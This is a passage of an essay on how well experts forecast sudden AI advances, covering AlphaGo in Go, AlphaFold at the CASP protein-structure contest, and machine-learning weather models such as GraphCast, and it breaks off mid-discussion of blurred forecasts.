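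Facebook was taking a similar approach. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described darkforest, a program that anyone could play against on KGS from 31 August 2015. Training a network took about two weeks on four GPUs. Tian and Zhu trained later versions to predict the next three moves instead of one, and the strongest of these reached 3 dan without search. With tree search it reached 5 dan, about level with Crazy Stone and Zen. Companies other than DeepMind could use the public method, but it did not guarantee a program as strong as AlphaGo.

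The match with Fan Hui was private, with only a few spectators, according to Scientific American. Google announced the result on 27 January 2016, when the paper appeared. For almost sixteen weeks, outsiders did not know that a program had beaten a professional, how strong AlphaGo was or that its value network worked. Anyone who made a forecast in December 2015 was predicting an event that had already happened. This secrecy can't explain the dates Coulom and Levy predicted, because both made their forecasts much earlier.

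### Brundage's case against the surprise

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that people were exaggerating how sudden the advance was. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee began, he wrote that he knew of "no rigorous effort to elicit expert opinion" about the future of computer Go. He thought the claim that experts had believed the victory was a decade away was based on selected, unscientific examples.

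The references in DeepMind's paper support him. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the feat to be at least a decade away, citing three works. Two were from 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed, and the third was the Wired article with Coulom's guess. Schaeffer wrote the 2000 work but had changed his mind by 2014.

Brundage also named people who had expected faster progress. About a year before the match, he had asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, reported that experts at a meeting around the same time had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large organization could speed up progress. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted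 superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

These examples are as selective as the pessimistic ones, and Brundage reported most of them after the result was known. Yamashita's success is less impressive than it looks, because programs fell behind his trend after 2011 and AlphaGo then made up the difference. Still, the examples show that not everyone in the subfield expected a long wait. The experts at Champandard's meeting had also considered the possibility that Levy left out.

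Brundage also argued that much of the advance came from hardware and effort. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest version used far more computing power than any earlier Go program he knew of. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, while one or two people at Facebook had built darkforest. Comparing Crazy Stone with the largest AlphaGo mixed the best result for small teams with modest hardware and the best result for large teams with massive hardware, which he thought forecasters should track separately.

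The ratings support only part of this argument. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, to more than 800 points above Crazy Stone's, and a small team could have afforded that machine. Going from two GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only another 430 points.

Crazy Stone would not have reached Fan Hui's level even on AlphaGo's hardware. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 processors to the 1,202 used by the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui is a little over five doublings, so Crazy Stone's rating would have risen to about 2,450 at most, still more than 450 points below Fan Hui's.

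Brundage's argument is stronger for training hardware. DeepMind ran 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the move-prediction network, and for another eight days to train the others. Few earlier Go programmers could have done that, and the researchers at Edinburgh had said computing time was their main limit. The size of the team probably mattered too, but its effect is impossible to separate from that of the team's ideas.

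Brundage still called AlphaGo an impressive achievement, perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. He extrapolated from DeepMind's hardware results to the longer thinking time of the coming match and found that more computation alone might bring AlphaGo close to Lee's level. Since DeepMind was also improving the program, he gave it a very good chance of winning.

### The size of the jump

The eight-GPU version was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, or about 4.2 dan at 230 points per dan. The version that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points stronger, or about 5.3 dan. At the earlier rate of one dan a year, the advance equaled four or five years of progress, or three to five after subtracting the time since the last version of Crazy Stone. This is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. The gap is smaller still when measured from the new version of Zen, which, according to Brundage,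 briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Crazy Stone's best rank was 6 dan.

The result against Lee implies a larger advance. Brundage put Lee's rating at about 3,500, which is 1,571 points (nearly seven dan) above Crazy Stone's. A program gaining one dan a year from 2015 would have reached that level in about 2022. This estimate is rough because the conversion from Elo points to years comes from amateur ranks and may not hold among professionals.

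On this estimate, AlphaGo was about six years ahead of the trend when it beat Lee. That lead accounts for most of Coulom's error of about eight years, but less than a third of Levy's error of about nineteen. Even without AlphaGo, Levy's date was about thirteen years later than the trend implied. If the recent slowdown had continued, with programs improving by, say, half a dan a year, they would have reached Lee's level in about 2029. Coulom's forecast would then have been too early for the programs he knew, and Levy's would still have been too late.

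## Protein structure prediction, 2018–2020

DeepMind surprised specialists in protein structure prediction in 2018, when it entered their main contest for the first time and won. It surprised them again in 2020 by winning by a far larger margin, even though everyone in the subfield knew by then that it was competing. One of the best-informed researchers in the subfield had not expected results that good until the late 2020s.

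A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Myoglobin, for example, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the iron binds the oxygen. Biologists can easily find the order of a protein's amino acids, but measuring its shape in the laboratory often takes years and can cost millions of dollars. Researchers in structure prediction try to compute the shape from that order.

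### CASP and its accuracy score

In the 1980s and 1990s, many prediction methods looked good when their inventors published them but failed when other scientists tried them on different proteins, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020). John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to test such methods more strictly.

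CASP takes place every two years. Laboratories tell the organizers about proteins whose shapes they have measured, or will soon measure, but have not made public. The organizers release the amino-acid sequences, and teams have several weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. *Target highlights in CASP13* (2019) reports that 36 laboratory groups from 14 countries offered 75 proteins and protein complexes for the 2018 round, CASP13, and that 67 remained after cancellations. Nobody can tune a program to unpublished answers, so a high score at CASP is better evidence than one on a public test.

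For some targets, a program can start from the known shape of a related protein, called a template. The hardest targets have no usable template, and CASP has traditionally classified them as "free modeling."

The main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (2024) gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 angstrom (Å) of their measured positions, and *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimeter. If a prediction places 40% of the amino acids within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) ÷ 4 = 70.

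Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, explained roughly what the scores mean in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

| GDT_TS | Quality of the prediction |
|---|---|
| About 20 | No better than random |
| About 50 | Roughly the right overall shape |
| About 70 | An accurate overall shape |
| Above 90 | Correct in detail, including the side chains that branch off the main chain |

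GDT_TS gives partial credit at four distance cutoffs, so a steady improvement in accuracy should raise the score fairly steadily. A sudden jump in the score is therefore unlikely to be a threshold effect.

### Ten flat years and two good rounds

AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) plots the best team's average score on free-modeling targets, which was almost flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* (2022), a review, describes slow but real progress on easier proteins and says the difficult ones were intractable until 2016. A forecaster who extended the flat line in 2012 would have expected almost no progress on the hardest proteins by 2020.

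The accuracy of predictions began to rise when researchers learned to infer a protein's shape from its evolution. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may work again only if the other becomes negative. Researchers can line up many versions of the protein in a multiple sequence alignment and look for positions that tend to change together. These positions are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

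Early programs used this information to predict contacts, meaning pairs of amino acids less than 8 Å apart, and then searched for a shape that fitted them. The gain at CASP11 in 2014 was small because most of the free-modeling targets had too few known relatives. The method performed better at CASP12 in 2016.

Jinbo Xu, now at the University of Chicago, and his group then improved the contact predictions with a deep neural network. The network processed the evidence for all pairs of positions at once, so it could use the overall pattern to correct weak or misleading evidence about a single pair. AlQuraishi considers Xu's 2016 paper the first to show a real effect of deep learning on structure prediction.

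### The first AlphaFold

DeepMind entered CASP13 with a system called AlphaFold and a team of about ten researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning. Like the academic programs, AlphaFold started from a multiple sequence alignment. But for each pair of amino acids, its network predicted the probability that the distance between them fell within each of a series of ranges, not just whether they were in contact.

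AlphaFold then turned these probabilities into a penalty for each possible distance. In simplified form, the penalty for placing a pair at distance *d* is

−log(*P*(*d*) ÷ *P*₀(*d*))

where *P* is the network's probability for that distance and *P*₀ is a reference probability that corrects for distances that are common anyway. With natural logarithms, a distance four times as probable as the reference gets a penalty of about −1.4, and one a quarter as probable gets about +1.4. AlphaFold added up the penalties for all pairs, together with a conventional estimate of physical energy, and moved the chain in small steps that lowered the total. The team had first tried more complicated ways of folding the chain. It discovered only halfway through CASP13 that this simple one was enough.

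AlQuraishi found that AlphaFold's gain on free-modeling targets was about 1.8 times the average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12. The second-best entry, from Yang Zhang's group, was almost exactly on trend. At that rate, AlphaFold had made 3.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of about 1.6 years by AI Impacts' formula.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The gain from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large as AlphaFold's, so progress had not sped up since the previous round. Either gain would look very large compared with the flat decade. AlQuraishi told readers to take his figure with "a mountainful of salt", because it rested on only a few recent rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies.

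CASP's official ranking makes AlphaFold's lead look larger. It adds up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for all teams. AlphaFold's total on the free-modeling targets was 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* (2022). But a z-score also depends on how close together the other teams are, so a 44% higher total does not mean the predictions were 44% more accurate. When AlQuraishi included the targets with templates, Zhang's group was not far behind.

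### Why about ten newcomers beat hundreds of specialists

AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, were working on structure prediction. They had decades of experience, and he called their defeat an indictment of academic science.

He put much of the blame on secrecy between rounds. Groups guarded their discoveries until CASP announced its results, so ideas spread through the subfield only about once every two years. Machine learning researchers typically share results every few months. DeepMind's team was much smaller than the academic community, but its members could presumably exchange ideas all the time.

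This secrecy also kept two groups from combining their ideas. By 2018 Xu's group was predicting distances, which are more informative than contacts, but it used only the most probable distance for each pair of residues and a simple program to fold the chain. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had I-TASSER, a much more sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivaled AlphaFold.

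A shortage of research engineers put university laboratories at a further disadvantage. They employed almost no professional software engineers at competitive salaries, and AlQuraishi thought training large networks was mainly a software problem. He guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network. DeepMind might not have found the simple ideas without the ability to test and discard many complicated ones quickly.

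He was harsher about the drug companies, which had far more reason than Google's parent company to care about protein shapes but had spent almost nothing on predicting them. A forecaster looking for companies with the money and motive to enter the subfield would probably have thought of drug companies before DeepMind.

Xu published a paper on his distance prediction method a few weeks before the CASP13 results became public, and AlQuraishi recalled talk among some researchers that Xu's approach would come first. Predicting distances did prove important, but DeepMind made better use of it and won.

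### Was the first advance within academic reach?

AlQuraishi correctly expected academic groups to make substantial improvements soon, since half of AlphaFold's gain had come from simple ideas. David Baker's group built trRosetta, which outperformed the 2018 AlphaFold with a smaller network, according to *CASP14* (2020), a doctoral student's account of the next round from the Oxford Protein Informatics Group. The Baker and Zhang groups said they had trained their models for that round on roughly four GPUs for a couple of weeks, so matching the first AlphaFold did not require a large company's computers.

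But by then the academics knew what worked, because DeepMind had given two talks at CASP13 with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. trRosetta is good evidence that a university group could build such a system after hearing those talks, but much weaker evidence that one would have invented it alone. The student and some colleagues also tried to run DeepMind's published code, but they got no meaningful results because the part that prepared the network's inputs was missing.

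Xu's work is better evidence of what academics could have done alone, because he seems to have arrived at distance prediction independently. But he had not gone on to use all the probabilities to guide the folding. AlQuraishi thought researchers found this step hard to see because they were so used to predicting contacts and passing them to a complex folding program. AlQuraishi guessed, while admitting this was speculative, that the combined gain might have appeared at CASP14 without DeepMind, which would mean DeepMind brought the advance forward by about two years.

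### AlphaFold 2

John Jumper, who led the project, told Scientific American that the DeepMind team first tried to improve its 2018 system but made little further progress. The team then designed a new one. DeepMind gave few details at CASP14, but its presentation made four changes clear.

The 2018 system summarized the alignment as statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to the network. AlphaFold 2 takes in the aligned sequences themselves, so it can use patterns that involve more than two positions. Its network also learns which sequences to weight most heavily and can give little weight to those that do not belong in the alignment.

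DeepMind also trained the whole system to produce an accurate final shape. The old network had learned only to predict distances. Because it predicted each one separately, it could produce a set that no shape can have, such as 5 Å from A to B, 5 Å from B to C, and 15 Å from A to C. A system that outputs a shape can't produce inconsistent distances like these.

Another part of the network works directly with positions in three-dimensional space. DeepMind designed it so that turning a protein around does not change the predicted shape, so the network does not have to learn the same structure in every orientation. AlphaFold 2 also uses the known shapes of related proteins as input. It repeats its calculations to refine the result. According to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, the first attempt often scored 70–80, and a few repetitions raised the score above 90.

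Some of these ideas were familiar to AlQuraishi. He had built one of the first academic systems trained end to end in this way, although it did poorly at CASP13 because it used less evolutionary information. His lab had also spent two years on networks that work directly in three dimensions, but the computing power they needed had slowed the lab down.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which it considered roughly equal to 100–200 GPUs. The Oxford student estimated that renting the hardware to repeat the training would cost between $25,000 and $200,000, but that the total computing cost, including the experiments that led to the design, was probably several million dollars. A well-funded university group could have afforded the final training run but not those earlier experiments.

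AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. According to Moult, it scored around 90 on moderately difficult targets, while the best of the other teams typically scored about 75. For some proteins, it scored almost 90 while the next-best team scored about 20, no better than random. The assessors found the CASP14 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets can't explain AlphaFold 2's scores.

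### A forecast that took DeepMind into account

AlQuraishi forecast in his 2018 post that predictions might get a protein's overall shape right in about four years, with an average score of about 85, if the trend continued with AlphaFold's result included. He added that there was no real reason to expect this without new ideas. He compared his expectations with the outcome in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

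| What AlQuraishi expected in 2018 | Expected date | Result at CASP14 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate overall shapes (median GDT_TS of 70–90) | About 2022 | Exceeded |
| Correct fine detail (above 90 for most targets) | Late 2020s, about ten years away | Median of 92.4 |
| Median error of 4 Å in the position of the main chain | 2022 | 1.6 Å |

AlphaFold 2 reached the first goal two years early and the second about eight years early. The ten-year estimate is weaker evidence than the four-year one, because AlQuraishi had not written it down in 2018 and reported it only after he knew the result. But people are more likely to misremember a forecast in their own favor, and the ten-year estimate makes him look worse.

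The figures in angstroms also depend on how error is measured. The Oxford student found that only 36% of AlphaFold 2's predictions had an error under 2 Å, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 1.6 Å unless the two figures cover different parts of the proteins. The GDT_TS scores are a safer basis for judging the forecast.

AlQuraishi knew about DeepMind when he made this error. He had spent CASP13 discussing methods with its researchers, including Jumper, had called them a world-class team, and had included their first result in his trend. If anything, he thought other people had become too optimistic. He warned that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", so the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur.

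His forecast was about right for every group except one, which he underestimated even though he knew it well. He noted that the next-best group at CASP14 was roughly on course for a median error of 4 Å in 2022.

AlQuraishi still underestimated DeepMind after hearing that it was going to declare the problem solved. He assumed that it had repeated its 2018 performance and made four years of progress in two, which would have meant a median score of about 80. A few days later he learned the actual score, and he wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast.

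AlQuraishi did not know what DeepMind had been working on since 2018, so secrecy contributed to the error in his forecast. But the DeepMind team could not have told him in 2018 either, because it had not yet found out that its old approach would stall or designed a replacement. AlQuraishi's own explanation was that nobody had known whether a solution was possible. Engineers can estimate the remaining work when they know which pieces a solution needs, but researchers did not know the pieces before AlphaFold 2, so the problem might have taken a year, a decade or a century.

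Other specialists were at least as surprised. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist who had been a CASP assessor, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. The 2020 advance is therefore better evidence that progress is uneven than that specialists overlooked other research groups. Overlooking other groups probably played a larger part in the surprise of 2018.

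### What "solved" meant

Moult said of AlphaFold 2, "In some sense the problem is solved." The words "in some sense" were necessary because "protein folding" refers to several problems. AlphaFold 2 predicted the most stable shape of a single chain, given the sequences of related proteins. It did not predict how several chains fit together, which other shapes a protein can take, or how the chain moves as it folds.

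Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions for single chains scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, which can change a chain's shape. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used for flexible proteins, so the measured shapes may also have been uncertain. DeepMind had trained the system on a public database that overrepresents proteins that crystallize easily. AlphaFold 2's accuracy at CASP therefore did not guarantee the same accuracy on every protein in nature.

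AlQuraishi still defended the word "solved". He argued that most of the remaining cases had become engineering problems, which might take enormous effort but no longer required a discovery. He made an exception for the process of folding, which he thought might take five years or a hundred to solve. He also predicted that extending the method from single chains to complexes would be easier than solving single chains had been.

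Later results support him for single chains. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* reported that most groups produced good predictions for most targets in 2022. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) found a small gain in accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by CASP16 in 2024, probably because the best predictions were already about as close to the laboratory measurements as they could get. This is the flat top of an S-curve, and extending the 2018–2020 rise would have reached the score's maximum of 100 almost immediately.

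*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of a single domain (a part of a protein that folds on its own) as nearly solved, because teams at CASP16 found the right fold for every target. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2025) adds that this success applies mainly to proteins with at least a distant relative of known shape. It remains harder to predict the structures of proteins with few known relatives, such as many viral proteins, and the effects of single mutations.

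### Complexes, drugs and general-purpose models

Progress on protein complexes has been more gradual. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict the structures of molecules other than proteins. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found it slightly better on protein complexes than systems based on AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures to choose from. Even so, a collaboration that includes DeepMind recently added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the public AlphaFold database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

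Structure prediction is further behind for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* (2026) reports that even the best CASP16 predictions for complexes of several RNA molecules rarely got the overall shape right. The organizers have shifted the contest towards such problems. By CASP's count in mid-2026, 35 of the 90 targets released for CASP17 were RNA and another five combined proteins with RNA or DNA.

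In 2020, AlQuraishi suspected that many researchers would leave the subfield, but 269 groups registered for CASP17, including 74 automatic prediction servers. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for single chains. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which is based on the center's announcement.

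AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold openly. He had criticized drug companies for ignoring protein structure prediction, but they now pay for much of OpenFold's computing, partly because they do not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026). Five of them further trained OpenFold3 on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to other molecules, many of them possible drugs, without showing each other the structures. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the resulting model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases of the kind that matters most for designing drugs, compared with about a third for the standard version. No independent researchers have reviewed the work yet.

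General-purpose AI models are also starting to attempt structure prediction. In November 2026, OpenAI tested several of its language models without giving them access to specialized biology programs. It scored their predictions from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually means the right fold. The average rose from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased research model, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. ESMFold2, a specialized system that the research organization Biohub (2026) released in May, scored 0.93. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested AI coding agents on the same task. They predicted shapes reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and known structures, but much less accurately without that access.

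## Weather forecasting, 2018–2026

Conventional weather forecasts had been improving steadily for about forty years when machine-learning models caught up with them in 2022, whereas protein structure prediction had gone through a flat decade before its sudden advances. Three of the four models that led the change in weather forecasting came from the technology companies Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind. As late as 2021, specialists thought that replacing the conventional system would take fundamental breakthroughs.

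### One day per decade

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reported that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. This trend implied that a seven-day forecast would be equally accurate by 2025.

Meteorologists usually test forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km above the ground. Maps of this height show the large weather systems. Meteorologists subtract the normal height from both the forecast map and the map of what happened, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. Bauer and colleagues count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60% and as highly accurate if it is above 80%.

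A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of it, so a program adjusts a recent short forecast to fit the new observations. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result the analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture will change over a short time step. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the date of the forecast. In 2015, global models made this calculation at about half a billion points per step.

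Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than the gaps in the grid, so the model needs approximate formulas for them. Small errors in the analysis also grow as the forecast goes on. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to see how far the outcomes spread.

Researchers could improve each part of this system separately, which helps explain the steady gains. Some improvements were large but spread slowly. One method of data assimilation took more than ten years to develop, and the main weather services adopted it one after another between 1997 and 2009. Researchers could also check every forecast against the weather that followed, so they soon learned whether a change had helped. This pattern is close to Hanson's picture of research as the sum of many small advances.

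### What specialists expected of machine learning

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization, produces the global forecast that meteorologists generally consider the most accurate. Two of its researchers, Dueben and Bauer (2018), asked in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models* whether a neural network trained on past weather could compete with a physics-based model.

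They built a small test model that predicted the 500-hectopascal height at 1,860 points around the world. The network learned to predict the change over one hour, and they applied it repeatedly to forecast further ahead. The best version calculated the change at each point from a 9-by-9 block of points around it. For five days, its forecasts were better than assuming that nothing would change. At first they also beat a physics-based model with a very coarse grid. But their accuracy fell quickly after a couple of days, and no version stayed stable for more than about two weeks.

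Dueben and Bauer saw several obstacles to a full-sized version:

- The network would have to capture long chains of influence, such as tropical storms that send out waves and shift the jet stream far away.
- Steps longer than an hour had made the results much worse, and a finer grid would probably need even shorter steps.
- Satellite records covered only a few decades, and climate change made the older years a less reliable guide.
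- Nothing in the network forced it to obey physical laws such as the conservation of mass.

They recommended starting with short-range forecasts. Of forecasts for the medium range, up to about ten days ahead, and beyond, they wrote, "It will be difficult for these models to compete with conventional models." Their evidence was thin, because they had tried only a simple type of network and measured its error on ten forecasts. They acknowledged that they had not tested every option and left open whether networks would ever compete.

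In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) considered the more ambitious goal of replacing the whole system, including data assimilation, with neural networks that turn raw observations directly into forecasts. They thought it "not inconceivable" that conventional models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed before this goal comes into reach".

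The group, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, listed properties of weather data that are difficult for neural networks. Weather varies on many scales at once, its variables are correlated in ways that change over time, and storms can form and vanish within hours. Extremes are also rare. A given place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade, so a network has few examples to learn from. Researchers were working on most of these problems separately, but no method handled them all. Schultz and colleagues expected success to depend on building physical laws into the networks.

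They also noted that some pessimistic meteorologists had tried very simple networks and then used the poor results to dismiss much more powerful ones.

Neither paper gave a date or a probability, so their predictions can't be scored like Coulom's and Levy's forecasts for Go. But a reader in 2021 would hardly have expected a neural network to beat ECMWF's ten-day forecast by the end of 2022.

### Four models in ten months

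*Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, October 2021) presented a network that forecast six variables on a grid with a spacing of about 1.4 degrees, or roughly 155 km at the equator. The network was much more capable than the 2018 test model, but its grid was still coarse.

In February 2022, Keisler published *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, a sole-authored paper describing a model he had built. The model predicted six variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere on a one-degree grid, according to the benchmark paper *WeatherBench 2* (2023). It forecast six hours at a time, and Keisler trained it on forecasts of up to three days so that it would learn to limit the build-up of its errors.

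Later that month, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, introduced a model with a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree. The team came from Nvidia, which makes the processors most AI researchers use, and from several American universities and a national laboratory. In August, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported in a second *FourCastNet* paper that the model produced forecasts 80,000 times as fast as a conventional system. They described its accuracy only as "approaching" the state of the art.

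Huawei's team followed in November 2022 with *Pangu-Weather*. In December, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) presented a model from Google DeepMind and Google Research. According to that paper, the earlier models had begun to approach ECMWF's accuracy for a handful of variables up to seven days ahead.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator. It tracks 227 quantities at each point: five at the surface, such as temperature and wind, and six at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. A single state of the weather therefore consists of 235,680,480 numbers. GraphCast takes the current state and the state six hours earlier, and calculates

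next state = current state + *f*(current state, earlier state)

where *f* is a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable values. It works in three stages.

1. An encoder transfers the information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe.
2. A processor updates the mesh in 16 rounds. In each round, every point receives information from the points it is connected to and combines this with its own.
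3. A decoder transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change for each quantity.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. The researchers divided each triangle into four smaller ones and repeated this six times, keeping the connections from every stage. The shortest connections span about 110 km and the longest about 7,000 km, so a storm over the Pacific can affect the prediction for Europe within a few rounds of computation. Similar networks had already learned to simulate fluids.

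GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast by feeding its output back in as input 40 times, which takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

The researchers trained the network on weather data from 1979 to 2017, reducing the average squared error of its predictions. They began with one-step forecasts and gradually extended them to 12 steps, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

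| | Dueben and Bauer's test model | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 6 degrees | 0.25 degrees |
| Numbers in each weather state | 1,860 | 235,680,480 |
| Training data | 67,200 states, one hour apart | About 57,000 states, six hours apart |
| Years covered | 2010–2017 | 1979–2017 |
| Time step | 1 hour | 6 hours |

GraphCast trained on slightly fewer states than the 2018 model, but each state contained more than 100,000 times as many numbers. Dueben and Bauer had been wrong that a finer grid would need shorter time steps. GraphCast's grid was 24 times finer than theirs, yet its steps were six times longer. Their rule came from physics-based models, in which each point usually exchanges information only with its neighbors during a step. The rule was much less relevant to GraphCast because it had direct connections between distant points.

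### The test against ECMWF's forecast

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, then ECMWF's main single forecast, on weather from 2018, which GraphCast had not seen in training. They chose 69 of the 227 quantities and checked the forecasts of each at 12-hour steps up to ten days ahead, which gave 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%.

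HRES did best against GraphCast in the stratosphere, above most weather, where the researchers had given errors the least weight in training the model. GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the targets when the highest of the test's 13 levels was excluded, and on 99.7% when the highest two were. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Huawei's team had reported.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers judged each model against the type of analysis it starts from, so that neither began with a built-in error. They also used starting times at which both analyses included observations from up to three hours later. However, they left out rainfall, one of the things people most want to know from a forecast, because the rainfall data in the training record has known biases.

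A model can outperform another on 90% of targets by a small or a large margin. For the 500-hectopascal height, GraphCast's error was about 7–14% lower than the conventional forecast's. If a conventional forecast's error grows by a quarter from one day to the next, a forecast with 10% less error gains about half a day of range, or roughly five years of progress at one day per decade. This is only an illustration, but it suggests a jump in accuracy well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

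The gain in speed was much larger, since HRES took around an hour on a supercomputer, although it also had a finer grid. Someone who had extended the old trend in accuracy would have been wrong by only a few years, but expecting machine learning to stay uncompetitive in medium-range forecasting would have meant misjudging the direction of the subfield.

### The public record behind the new models

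Keisler, Huawei and Google DeepMind did not need their own satellites, weather stations or physics-based models, because ECMWF had already turned decades of observations into ERA5, an hourly record of the global atmosphere from 1959 onwards that anyone can use. ECMWF made it by reanalysis, applying a single modern data-assimilation system to old observations. The result has no gaps and is more consistent than the analyses weather services made at the time.

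Three ECMWF researchers, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, point out in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of machine-learning forecast systems depend on ERA5 and on ECMWF's current analysis. ECMWF's conventional physics-based model filled in what the instruments had missed in ERA5, so the new models learned partly from the output of the system they later outperformed. Lam and colleagues acknowledged this, and wrote that GraphCast should not be seen as a replacement for traditional methods.

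In 2021, Schultz and colleagues had asked whether neural networks could replace the entire forecasting system. GraphCast replaced only the physics-based model, which calculates each state of the atmosphere from the previous one, so their statement that replacing the entire system would take fundamental breakthroughs was not strictly wrong. But they had also thought that neural networks were better suited to replacing the entire system than the model alone, and replacing the model alone turned out to be easier.

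The specialists wrongly expected larger networks to run into the same problems as small ones. That mistake explains their surprise better than ignorance of the data or the companies does. Dueben and Bauer had trained their own network on ERA5 and had advised others to start with that kind of data. Several members of the GraphCast team had published a method for forecasting rain from radar images in 2021, so DeepMind's interest in weather was public. Lam and colleagues also thanked Keisler for his advice, along with Dueben and others at ECMWF.

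### Blur, extremes and starting conditions

Critics of the new models could point out that the usual error score favors blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 30 meters per second to one of two equally likely towns and leave the other calm. A forecast of the storm for one town is exactly right half the time and off by 30 in both towns otherwise, so its average squared error is 450. A blurred forecast of 15 in both towns describes weather that can't happen, but it is always off by 15, so its average squared error is only 225.

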